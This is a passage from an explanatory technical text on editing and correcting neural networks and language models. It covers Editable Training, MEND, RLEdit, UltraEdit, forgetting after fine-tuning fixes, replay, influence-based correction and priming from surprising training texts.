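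Editable Training learns the learning rate η together with the weights. For a one-step edit with gradient g, the derivative of the loss with respect to η is −∇L(θ′)·g, where ∇L(θ′) is the gradient of the two editing terms, L_edit and L_loc, at the edited weights. Training raises η if a slightly longer step would reduce the loss, and lowers η otherwise. L_edit pushes η up until edits succeed, and L_loc pushes it down when edits disturb other images.

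With a small locality constant, c_loc = 0.01, Editable Training cut the drawdown of RMSProp in block 3 from 1.77% to 0.86%. The error rate before any edit was 6.31%, practically the same as without Editable Training. Edits took slightly more steps on average, 4.13 instead of 3.11. Drawdown fell even more for plain gradient descent on the whole network, from 3.8% to 1.42%.

Raising c_loc to 0.1 reduced the drawdown further, to 0.65%, but raised the error rate before any edit to 7.19%. This makes the larger constant a worse choice for anyone who expects to make only a few corrections. After one edit, the network trained with the smaller constant has an error rate of about 7.17%, no worse than the other network's before any edit. If the damage from successive edits simply added up, the larger constant would give a lower error rate only from the fifth edit onward.

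Editable Training also made training about 2.5 times slower. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original task, needs no special training beforehand. Added to RMSProp, it reduced the drawdown to 1.24%, though 1.9% of edits then failed. So more than half of the improvement from Editable Training can be achieved at the time of the edit.

### ImageNet and translation

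Sinitsin and colleagues applied Editable Training as a fine-tuning stage on pretrained ImageNet classifiers, because training one from scratch just to make it easier to edit would take a lot of computation. The fine-tuning took less than 48 hours on one consumer graphics card, and each later edit took under 150 milliseconds.

Editable Training helped much more when the edits were made in a new layer. With edits to an existing block of ResNet-18, it lowered the drawdown only from 3.89% to 3.78%. With a new layer added near the end and only that layer edited, the drawdown fell to 0.57%. Some of this improvement came from training the enlarged network to imitate the original. That training alone lowered the drawdown to 2.80%, from 9.18% when the new layer was left at its random starting weights. DenseNet-169, a deeper network, showed the same pattern, with a drawdown of 9.05% with random weights,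 1.67% after training to imitate the original and 0.96% after Editable Training. On the natural adversarial examples with their true labels, the editable ResNet-18 had a drawdown of 0.31%. This fell to 0.15% when the random labels used in training matched how highly networks typically rank the true label of such photographs.

The researchers also checked whether a correction carries over to similar images. For each of the 1,000 hard photographs, they found the most similar image in the test set, edited the network on altered copies of the photograph, then tested it on altered copies of the similar image. The edited network gave the new label 86.7% of the time. They count this as a success because a network shouldn't repeat an old mistake in a slightly different setting. But the most similar image may show something else, in which case giving it the new label would be collateral change.

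Their last experiment used a German-to-English translation model. An edit counted as successful when it made the wanted translation more probable than every alternative on a list. The researchers measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. The ordinary model scored 34.77 before editing and lost 0.76 points per edit. The model trained with Editable Training lost 0.35 points per edit at the same learning rate of 0.001, and its score before editing was no lower.

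Cutting the learning rate by more than two-thirds, to 0.0003, halved the remaining loss to 0.17 points and raised the average number of steps from 3.07 to 5.5. In a linear model, smaller steps would help only by letting training stop closer to the decision boundary. In this model, they may also have led the weights along a less damaging path, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### MEND

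Editable Training becomes impractical for large language models. It has to retrain the whole model before anyone knows which predictions will need correcting, and keep a copy of the original for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues couldn't fit it on their graphics processors for models with 2.7 billion weights or more. Their own method, Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition (MEND), trains small separate networks to convert a fine-tuning gradient into a better update, without retraining the model itself.

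The obvious difficulty is the size of the gradient. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so its gradient has 100 million entries. Even a linear map from this gradient to a basic update would need about two trillion weights.

MEND avoids this by using the structure of the gradient. Let u be the vector of inputs to a layer with weight matrix W, so that the layer's output is z = Wu. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The weight in row i and column j affects only output i, and it does so in proportion to input j. Its gradient is therefore δᵢuⱼ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is

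∇L = δuᵀ,

the outer product of the two vectors. The hand-worked classifier is the smallest case. It had the input u = (1, 2) and a single output with δ = −1.5, which gave the gradient (−1.5, −3). If there were a second output with δ = 0.5, the matrix would gain a second row, (0.5, 1). For the large layer, the two vectors contain 20,000 numbers between them, and those determine all 100 million entries. In a language model each token contributes one outer product, and the gradient is their sum.

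MEND then makes an edit as follows:

1. Run the model on the target input with the wanted answer, and record u and δ for each layer to be edited.
2. Rescale both vectors so that their entries have comparable sizes.
3. Pass them through a small editor network, which returns two new vectors, ũ and δ̃.
4. Change the layer's weights to W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a step size that MEND has learned for that layer.

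The edit changes the layer's output by −αδ̃(ũ·u′) for any other input that reaches the layer as u′. So ũ determines which inputs the edit affects, and δ̃ determines how the layer's output changes for them. Ordinary fine-tuning uses u itself instead of ũ, so it affects every input that overlaps with the target. An editor network can shrink the parts of u that unrelated inputs share and strengthen the parts that rephrasings share. In the linear example, replacing u = (1, 2) with ũ = (1, 0) would leave the score of (0, 0.5) unchanged.

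To train the editor networks, Mitchell and colleagues use a collection of practice edits. Each has a target input, a rephrasing and an unrelated input. MEND applies its edit for the target, and the training loss is then

0.1 × (−log p(a | rephrasing)) + KL on the unrelated input.

Training changes only the editor networks and the step sizes. The loss directly rewards generality and locality, whereas fine-tuning on one example uses neither the rephrasing nor the unrelated input. Before training, each editor network returns its input unchanged, so MEND starts as an ordinary gradient step, rescaled. On distilGPT-2, the share of successful edits fell from 86% to 27% without this starting point and to 2% without the rescaling.

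MEND and fine-tuning changed the same layers in the comparison. Fine-tuning could take up to 100 steps and stopped when the wanted answer ranked first, while MEND took one step. The success figures are averages over the target input and its rephrasings.

| Model | Task | Success, fine-tuning | Success, MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | Continuing a text | 29% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | Continuing a text | 55% | 81% |
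| GPT-J (6 billion) | Continuing a text | 80% | 88% |
| BERT-base (110 million) | Fact-checking | 76% | over 99% |
| BART-base (139 million) | Question answering | 96% | 98% |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | Question answering | 58% | 88% |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | Question answering | 87% | 89% |

MEND did better than plain fine-tuning on every model, but the margin varied widely. Fine-tuning came within two percentage points of MEND on BART-base and T5-XXL, and was furthest behind where the new answer was a ten-token continuation of a passage. MEND also did less damage in those cases. On GPT-J, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.031, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.125. Neither method lowered the accuracy of the question-answering and fact-checking models by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

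Fine-tuning with a locality penalty still didn't match MEND overall. On GPT-Neo, the penalty cut the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026, below MEND's 0.057, but success fell from 55% to 40%. Editable Training was competitive with MEND where it fitted in memory. On distilGPT-2 it beat MEND on both measures, with 93% success and less than half the rise in perplexity.

Most of these edits, like the random labels on CIFAR-10, were not real corrections. The text continuations, for example, came from another language model. Mitchell and colleagues also tried MEND on some real mistakes, using the true answers as targets, and found that it worked reliably.

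When MEND fails, it typically generalises too far. In one case, a T5 model edited to say that Opel makes the Astra still gave the right makers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now answered "Opel" for Ford's F-150 and Volkswagen's Golf. The unrelated inputs in MEND's training were random questions, which rarely resemble the edit target, so the training loss did little to penalise changes to the answers to other questions about car makers.

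### RLEdit and UltraEdit

MEND trains its editor networks on gradients from the original model. Each edit changes the model, and after enough edits its gradients no longer resemble the ones used in training. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, found that editors of this kind tend to fail after about 100 edits. Retraining the editor on the changed model every few batches helped very little.

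The RLEdit method keeps the outer products and the editor networks but trains the networks on whole sequences of edits. Each edit stays in the model, so the next gradient comes from the changed model. At every step, a reward penalises a wrong answer on the new fact, changed predictions on unrelated inputs, loss of the previous ten edits, and a large update. An edit from ten steps back counts about 60% as much as the current one. Training adds up the rewards over the whole sequence before adjusting the editor.

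Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent and the language model as its environment, but the reward is the negative of a loss, which the program differentiates directly. The main changes from MEND are that the training edits accumulate and the loss includes earlier edits. These changes raised success over 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, from zero with MEND to 89%.

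RLEdit still edits the same layers every time. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a second network that takes the gradients as input and selects half of those layers for each edit. After 8,000 edits, choosing the layers at random gave almost the same success rate as HiEdit (80% to 81%, compared with 82%) but a lower locality score (30 to 34, compared with 48). As with ResNet-18, the choice of layers mattered much more for the side effects than for the correction itself.

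Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, did away with the trained editor. Their method takes the same two vectors as MEND, the layer's input h and the gradient at its output, at the position of the answer. It rescales them using averages that it updates as edits arrive, and turns the rescaled gradient into a wanted change v in the layer's output, with a fixed step size of one millionth. It then solves for the weight change Δ that comes closest to producing all the wanted changes in a batch while staying small:

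Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

The rows of H are the layer inputs h and the rows of V are the wanted changes v. For a single edit, the formula reduces to hvᵀ / (1 + ‖h‖²), which is again an outer product. Apart from the added 1, the denominator is the squared length of the input, as in the passive-aggressive update for linear classifiers. UltraEdit therefore needs no practice edits or training, and it can edit a model with seven billion weights on a consumer graphics card.

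Because nothing is trained, the method depends heavily on the rescaling. When Gu and colleagues removed it, average success over three models fell from 84% to 36%, the same as before any editing. The edits probably did almost nothing, because raw gradients multiplied by one millionth are too small to change an answer. Gu and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that rescaling keeps edits stable. When they kept the rescaling but stopped updating its averages, success fell to 1%, far below the unedited models' 36%.

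## Language-model errors fixed one at a time

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) collected real mistakes by language models, fixed them with ordinary fine-tuning, and recorded which previously correct answers each fix made wrong. Most of the edits described so far instead gave a network an arbitrary or machine-written answer. Jin and Ren used BART0, which has 400 million weights, and two sizes of FLAN-T5, with 780 million (Large) and 3 billion. All three had been trained on a broad mixture of tasks written as instructions.

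The basic experiment had four steps:

1. Ask the model questions from tasks outside its training and collect the ones it gets wrong. For BART0 these came from held-out tasks in P3, a public collection of prompts. For FLAN-T5 they came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects.
2. Take 30 gradient steps on one mistake, paired with the right answer.
3. Retest the model on 3,600 examples, 100 from each of 36 tasks it had trained on.
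4. Go back to the original weights and repeat with the next mistake.

An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. Before any fix, each model got about half of the 3,600 examples right. The fixes worked more than 95% of the time, but their side effects differed greatly between models.

| Model | Weights trained | Learning rate | Loss of earlier right answers per fix | Approximate number of answers |
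|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | All | 10⁻⁵ | 8.0% | 146 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | All | 10⁻⁴ | 0.15% | 2.5 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 1.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 0.03% | 0.6 |

These losses, like the drawdown in the image experiments, are net of newly right answers. Some of Jin and Ren's later runs even ended with more right answers than they started with. According to Jin and Ren, a fix causes errors on 1% to 10% of earlier examples, depending on the set-up. Even 1% of the answers that FLAN-T5 Large had right would be 17, so newly right answers probably offset most of the new errors in that model.

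The mistakes being fixed were of different kinds for different models, and Jin and Ren had tuned the learning rates for successful fixes, not for low damage, so the results don't show that BART0 is a more fragile model. When they later fixed a series of BART0's mistakes at a tenth of the rate, the total loss was 9.3%, hardly more than the 8.0% from one fix at the higher rate. Those fixes also worked more than 95% of the time at first, so the original rate was probably much higher than most of the mistakes required.

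### The learning rate in a stream of fixes

A maintainer usually has more than one mistake to fix, so Jin and Ren also fixed errors one after another, without going back to the original weights. At the end they checked how many fixes still held and how many of the earlier answers were still right. They trained all the weights of FLAN-T5 Large, trying three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Fixes that still held at the end | Loss of earlier right answers |
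|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 50.7% | 24.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 82.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 81.1% | 1.8% |

With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the same model lost only 0.15% of its earlier right answers after one isolated fix. In the stream, it lost a quarter of them at that rate, and about half of the fixes were undone. If losses of 0.15% simply added up, it would take about 167 fixes to lose a quarter. Someone who tested the rate only on isolated fixes would have had no reason to reject it, and Jin and Ren used it for isolated fixes.

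Both columns get worse at the high learning rate because each fix in a stream becomes one of the model's old answers once the next fix begins. Large steps correct each mistake reliably but then overwrite earlier corrections. Lowering the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ almost halved the loss of earlier answers and sacrificed only 1.5 percentage points of the fixes. That seems a good trade unless the fixes matter much more than the model's other answers.

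Testing fixes in isolation can also rank methods wrongly. FLAN-T5 Large lost slightly less per isolated fix with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (0.10% against 0.15%). In the stream, it lost more with LoRA (5.5% against 3.3%) and kept only 67.4% of the fixes.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues found the same difficulty in a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught it 1,000 facts in sequence, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. Full fine-tuning at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ left the model worse than before training, both on the new facts and on the old tests. Even at the best settings, its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA.

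Their own method limited the fall to 11% while learning the new facts at least as well. It replaces one layer of the network with a table of a million memory slots, and each token reads only a few of them. For each new fact, training changes only the 500 slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. This reduces the overlap between updates, whereas a lower learning rate only makes the overlapping updates smaller. However, the method requires a model that already has such a table.

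### Logit transfer

Jin and Ren illustrate the side effects with two seemingly unrelated questions. The question to be corrected asks which of four options is not a type of research that an evaluation could use. FLAN-T5 answered "Media release", but the dataset's answer was "Behavior study", which looks doubtful because a media release isn't research at all. The other, an old question, asks whether two sentences about losing weight quickly are duplicates. FLAN-T5 had correctly answered "Duplicates", but after the fix it answered "Not duplicates".

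The logits for the first word of each answer show how this happened.

| Input | Token | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research question (target) | Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 | +0.84 |
| | Media | −2.03 | −2.18 | −0.15 |
| | Not | −6.05 | −9.43 | −3.38 |
| | Duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 | −3.78 |
| Weight-loss question | Not | −2.30 | −2.56 | −0.26 |
| | Duplicates | −2.23 | −2.63 | −0.40 |

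On the research question, the fix changed "Not" and "Duplicates" by far the most, but neither word belongs in the answer and the changes did not affect it. "Not" was about 1/56 as probable as "Media" before the fix and about 1/2,200 as probable as "Behavior" after it. A small part of the same change carried over to the weight-loss question, where these two words were the leading candidates. "Duplicates" had led "Not" by only 0.07 and fell by 0.14 more, so "Not" moved ahead.

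Jin and Ren call this logit-change transfer. The gradient of the loss with respect to an improbable token's logit is close to zero, so the training objective can hardly have pushed "Duplicates" down directly. The fix more likely shifted the network's internal state, which affects the logits of all tokens. A tiny shift was enough to change the weight-loss answer because the two words were nearly tied, with "Duplicates" at about 52% when only those two are compared.

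### Forecasting which answers a fix will spoil

Retesting a model on all its old examples after every fix takes a lot of computation. Jin and Ren wanted to predict the losses from information they could store in advance. In principle the gradient kernel does this. If Δz(x) is the change in the target's logits, the change for an old example x′ is approximately

Δz(x′) ≈ K(x′, x) K(x, x)⁻¹ Δz(x),

which is the linear classifier's ratio in matrix form. The trouble is the size of K. For a three-token answer and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are 90,000 logits, so the matrix has 8.1 billion entries for every pair of examples.

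Their simplified forecaster replaces the product of the two kernel matrices with one learned number for each pair of answer positions, nine in this case. It computes these numbers from the two examples and uses the same ones for every token in the vocabulary. This assumes that all logit changes at a position carry over in the same proportion, but in the weight-loss example they did not. "Not" carried over at 0.26/3.38, or 8%, and "Duplicates" at 0.40/3.78, or 11%. A single proportion would have had to exceed 0.07/0.40, or 17.5%, to reverse their order. So if the forecaster used only the first position, it could not reproduce both the small changes and the flip.

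Jin and Ren compared four forecasters. One simply predicts that the answers that earlier fixes spoiled most often will go wrong again. Another uses the logit formula with a fixed kernel, which it calculates from the network's final-layer states. The third is the learned version of the formula. The last drops logits altogether and estimates the probability of a loss as

σ(h(x′) · h(x) + b),

where h is a learned vector for each example, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and b reflects how often earlier fixes spoiled x′. If 10% of them did, b is −2.2. An inner product of zero then gives a probability of 10%, and an inner product of 3 raises it to 69%.

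The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of forecast losses that happened) with recall (the share of actual losses that the method forecast). A perfect score is 100.

| Forecaster | BART0, output layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 Large, output layer trained | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
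| Logits, fixed kernel | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Logits, learned kernel | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 40.9 |
| Learned similarity | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

The fixed kernel forecast well when only the output layer changed, because the inner product of final-layer states is then the true kernel. Once all the weights could change, this no longer held and the forecasts became inaccurate. The learned kernel recovered some of the accuracy. Jin and Ren regard it as a success on BART0 and a failure on FLAN-T5, whose logit changes were too complicated for such a small kernel to fit. They leave open which property of the models explains the difference. Even on BART0, the learned kernel beat past frequency by only 1.4 points, and on unfamiliar kinds of task it scored 30.6, against 46.2 for past frequency.

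The past frequency of forgetting is a strong baseline because some answers are easily forgotten whatever the model learns. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), Jin and Ren found the same in models with up to 13 billion weights, this time after fine-tuning on whole tasks. For the OLMo models, they measured how much fine-tuning on each of 85 tasks worsened predictions on about 140,000 documents. They gave each task one number for how much forgetting it causes and each document one number for how easily the model forgets it. Multiplying the two numbers explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. Describing forgetting in newer and more capable models took more numbers per task and document, so it depended more on what those models were learning.

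Neither shared words nor the inner product of gradients had a correlation above 0.1 with actual forgetting. This seems to count against the gradient kernel, but training on a whole task moves the weights much further than one fix does, so a kernel measured at the start may no longer apply. Testing 30 documents after training and predicting the rest from earlier tasks with a similar pattern of losses worked better. A shop recommends products in the same way, from the purchases of similar customers. The gain over the older learned-similarity method was modest, with an F1 score of 58.2 compared with 55.5 on one instruction-tuned model.

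Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, examined how far predictions based on small weight changes can be trusted. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, they tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong answer. They measured how some small weight changes affected the margin and used the results to predict the effects of others. These predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered forecasts of forgetting all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the predictions.

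They found a way to tell which facts are safe. Let a be the distance from a fact's margin to a boundary just above zero, and let R be a limit on how far the margin could shift because its sensitivity to the weights changes during training. Their full formula guarantees that a fact is safe only if R is smaller than a and the random variation between training runs is small enough. These guarantees held in all 112 conditions, including some that wrote false CounterFact statements into the model. A simpler formula that ignored R failed on 34 facts, all of which had R at least as large as a. The method assumes plain gradient steps. Under Adam, the effects of a nudge stopped scaling with its size after about ten steps, so the formula would not cover a 30-step fix.

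### Replaying old examples

Jin and Ren used their forecasts to choose which old examples to replay. Every ten steps of a fix, they added a batch of eight old examples and trained the model to reproduce its original outputs on them. Each fix used three batches, or 24 examples (six batches of four for the 3-billion-weight model). The table gives the loss of earlier right answers at the end of a stream.

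| Model and weights trained | No replay | Random examples | Examples forecast to be lost | Examples actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, all | 9.3% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 5.5% | 3.3% | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

The last column shows an ideal that requires retesting everything. The learned-similarity forecasts came close to it on FLAN-T5, even though their F1 scores were only about 43 to 52. Replay evidently doesn't need a complete list of the answers at risk, perhaps because rehearsing one of them also protects others like it. With replay, the share of fixes that still held either stayed the same or rose.

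When all of FLAN-T5 Large's weights were trainable, replaying the most frequently spoiled examples reduced the loss to 0.63%, nearly as low as the learned forecasts did. But with LoRA, the loss was 1.49% with that method and 0.30% with the learned forecasts. The forecasts became less accurate as streams grew longer. In one test, their F1 score fell from 40 after ten fixes to 12 after 200 because they missed a growing share of the losses. Keeping all earlier forecasts on the list raised the final score to 23.

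More replay can help in a stream of fixes but slightly hurt in an isolated one. With random examples on FLAN-T5 Large, raising the number of batches from three to 30 per fix turned a loss of 1.1% into a gain of 0.1% in a stream, but increased the loss from an isolated fix from 0.07% to 0.14%. Jin and Ren attribute that increase to overfitting on the replayed examples. It amounts to about one extra wrong answer in 3,600, which hardly matters in practice. Replay had very little damage to prevent after an isolated fix to this model, and much more in a stream.

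The value of forecasting depends partly on how it compares with replaying more random examples. Jin and Ren write that replaying three batches of forecast examples is more effective than replaying six random batches but less effective than replaying 15. But their published loss for six random batches is 0.089%, lower than the 0.58% for forecast examples. The 0.089% may be a misprint for 0.89%, which would fit their description.

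MEND, the trained gradient editor, lost 0.06% of earlier answers when making isolated fixes to FLAN-T5 Large with LoRA. This was less than fine-tuning lost with or without replay, but MEND fixed only 93.1% of the mistakes, compared with 95.7% for fine-tuning. The difference in lost answers between MEND and plain fine-tuning is less than one in 3,600, so fine-tuning's higher success rate seems more important for isolated fixes. Removing the part of MEND's training loss that protects other answers raised the share of lost answers to 0.61% without improving the success rate.

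Later work on ordinary fine-tuning, which uses far more than one example, also supports replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that including even 1% original data in the training mixture reduces forgetting, and that small models forget more than large ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model works just as well, so maintainers can use replay even if they haven't kept the training data.

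### Newer models

Two papers from 2026 repaired groups of related errors in newer models, which is harder than fixing a single answer. *RESCUE* (2026) limits each repair to a sparse circuit, a small set of internal parts that it links to the errors. After five repairs in a row, Qwen3-8B's average score on a group of standard tests fell only from 66.6% to 66.3%. As with FLAN-T5, some individual scores changed more than the average, with two tests up by two points, one down by three and another down by four. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 73% to 76% on a test of school mathematics but fell from 48% to 42% on a harder one.

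*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) reports a much worse result with LoRA on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. The training fixed 83.3% of the errors but lowered scores on tests of other abilities by 17 to 75 percentage points. A separate correction module, which adjusted the outputs of the unchanged model, fixed only 53.3% but preserved every ability tested. So the tiny losses from isolated fixes to FLAN-T5 are not good evidence that training on a whole collection of errors is safe.

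### Correcting through influential training examples

All these fixes train on the mistaken input itself. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, instead looked for the training examples behind a wrong prediction and took a few steps on those. An influence function estimates how giving a training example more weight would change the loss on another input. In its simplest form, a step on training example x changes the loss on target t by about

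−η ∇ℓ(t) · ∇ℓ(x),

where ℓ(t) is the loss with the model's current, wrong answer as the label. If the inner product is positive, training on x strengthens the wrong answer and x is a proponent. If it is negative, x is an opponent.

Schioppa and colleagues tested two ways to correct a prediction. The first changes the labels of the 50 strongest proponents to the answer wanted for the target, then trains on them. The second trains on the 50 strongest opponents with their labels unchanged. In both cases, they mixed these examples with ordinary training data and trained for up to 50 steps. For comparison, they relabelled 50 random training examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction.

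Both methods clearly beat random examples on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. On CIFAR-10 photographs, relabelled proponents raised a ResNet's success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Opponents did not work on CIFAR-10, since only 54% of them had the wanted label. An example that opposes "positive" is usually negative when there are only two classes, but CIFAR-10 has ten, so an example that opposes "plane" may not be a bird even when "bird" is the wanted label.

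These datasets have few labelling errors, so relabelling a proponent usually meant giving it a false label. The method makes more sense when the proponent's original label was wrong. To test this, Schioppa and colleagues picked 14 misclassified Wikipedia comments from a toxic-language dataset and paired each with a mislabelled proponent. Training on the proponent with its corrected label changed the prediction after an average of 3.0 steps and left 98.1% of other predictions unchanged. When they shuffled the pairs, changing the prediction took 5.1 steps and left 96.3% of the others unchanged. With only 14 cases, this result is suggestive at best. They also didn't test rephrasings or compare the method with fine-tuning on the target itself, which is simpler and avoids a search that can take two hours to set up.

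Schioppa and colleagues limited corrections to a few steps because influence estimates soon become unreliable. They proved that when two training runs differ only slightly in their loss, the gap between their weights can grow exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The gap did grow this way in BERT, where each additional 0.01 in that sum multiplied it by between 1.35 and 3.7 after an initial phase. The influence scores predicted changes in BERT's loss well for a few steps, but then the correlation between predicted and actual changes dropped to around zero. For ResNet, the correlation never exceeded about 0.3, which may be why the corrections helped less there.

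Later studies also suggest that relabelling influential examples is more useful than repeating them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small language models on controlled data and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to change how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better, and generally changed the models' behaviour more than rewriting the same number of random examples.

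## How one surprising sentence spreads to unrelated prompts

Fine-tuning can also make a model give the new answer to questions where that answer is wrong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a language model on a nonsensical text about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model began using "vermilion" for the colour of sand and human skin, and in one completion it described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

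Sun and colleagues call this priming, after the psychological effect in which exposure to one thing influences how a person responds to the next. In an earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) taught a Google model with eight billion weights that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. The model then used 79 for how fast mammals run, how far they travel and even their DNA content. Sensible sentences containing the same keywords caused much less priming. Priming can make the model produce a word that was previously very unlikely, whereas the logit transfer that Jin and Ren found mostly reordered words that were already close in likelihood.

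### The Outlandish dataset

To find out which texts cause priming, Sun and colleagues needed many that ended in the same word but made it more or less surprising. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, generate 1,320 texts and named the collection Outlandish. It has 12 keywords, three for each of four themes:

- Colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- Places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- Jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
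- Foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories ranging from true facts to randomly shuffled words. For example, a deliberately boring text about an art gallery mentions that the artist came from Tajikistan. In a fantastical text, a spicy tree-sap sculpture repels the solstice in Tajikistan.

The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text:

1. Measure the keyword's probability at the end of the text, and after several prompts on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand.
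2. Train the model on ordinary data in batches of eight, replacing one item in each batch with the Outlandish text. Do this for 20 consecutive batches if the ordinary data are instructions with answers, or 40 if they are Wikipedia articles.
3. Measure the same probabilities again.

The experiments used Adam with a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and covered two sizes of Google's PaLM-2, as well as Gemma-2B and Llama-7B. All are small and old by present standards. The set-up also differs from fine-tuning on one example alone, because the seven other items in each batch change the weights too. Those items may reduce the side effects somewhat, as replay does.

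### Memorisation and priming scores

Let k be the keyword, c the text that leads up to it, and q a test prompt on the same theme. With p for probabilities before training and p′ for those after it, the two scores are

memorisation = p′(k | c) / p(k | c)

priming = the average over all q of p′(k | q) / p(k | q).

A score of 1 means no change on average. Here is an example with made-up probabilities for "vermilion":

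| Prompt | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hurricane text | 0.00001 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
| The colour of sand | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 |
| The colour of polluted water | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 50 |
| The colour of human skin | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 2 |

The memorisation score is 80,000, and the priming score is (200 + 50 + 2)/3 = 84. Most of the priming score comes from one prompt, and even there the model would output "vermilion" only 2% of the time. So users might not notice any change even when the priming score is large. In the actual experiments they often would have noticed, because the keyword frequently replaced an answer that the model had given a high probability, such as "gray" for sand.

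Memorisation scores are hard to compare between texts because the maximum score depends on the keyword's starting probability. A keyword that starts at 0.00001 can score up to 100,000, while one that starts at 0.1 can't score above 10. Priming scores don't have this problem when the keyword is the same. All 110 "vermilion" texts share the same test prompts and starting model, so any difference in their priming scores must come from training.

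### Keyword probability as a predictor

Sun and colleagues tested which of eight measurements, taken before training, best predicted priming. The measurements included the text's length and readability, the model's loss on the whole text, and the keyword's probability. Keyword probability correlated most consistently with priming. When the model gave the keyword a probability below about 0.001, training on the text usually caused priming. Above that, there was very little priming. The pattern held for all three model families, both sizes of PaLM-2, and both kinds of ordinary training data.

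Even when the smaller PaLM-2 was trained on the text only once every 20 batches, rather than in consecutive batches, the relationship between keyword probability and priming was already clear after three presentations. Training on two texts from different themes at once caused about as much priming as training on either alone.

Priming was much weaker across themes. A text about vermilion made "vermilion" only a little more likely in prompts about countries or jobs. This fits local elasticity, the tendency of a gradient step to affect similar inputs most. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that learning new facts caused errors mainly about facts of the same type, but also some about other types.

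### What this means for corrections

The model often assigns a very low probability to the right answer in a correction, since otherwise it might have given that answer already. A model that still answers "Keir Starmer" could easily give "Andy Burnham" a probability below 0.001. After the correction, it might also name Burnham as chancellor or foreign secretary, much as T5-small also named its new president of Mexico as vice president.

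A maintainer can check for this risk before training by running the model once on the question and looking at the probability of the right answer. If that probability is very low, the locality test should, like CounterFact's, include closely related questions, such as who holds other government posts. But the threshold of 0.001 comes from short, mostly strange texts and one learning rate, so it may not apply to a brief factual correction in a newer model. Each token in a name also has its own probability, so "Andy" might be very unlikely after the question while "Burnham" is quite likely after "Andy".

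A correction may cause more errors elsewhere when it concerns someone or something famous. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) describes a graph of real-world facts in which two facts are connected if they share an entity. Updates involving popular knowledge spread errors more widely through this graph, reaching facts several links away. The British prime minister is connected to many facts, so a correction about him could have widespread side effects even if the model didn't give the right answer an especially low probability.

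### Why surprise spreads

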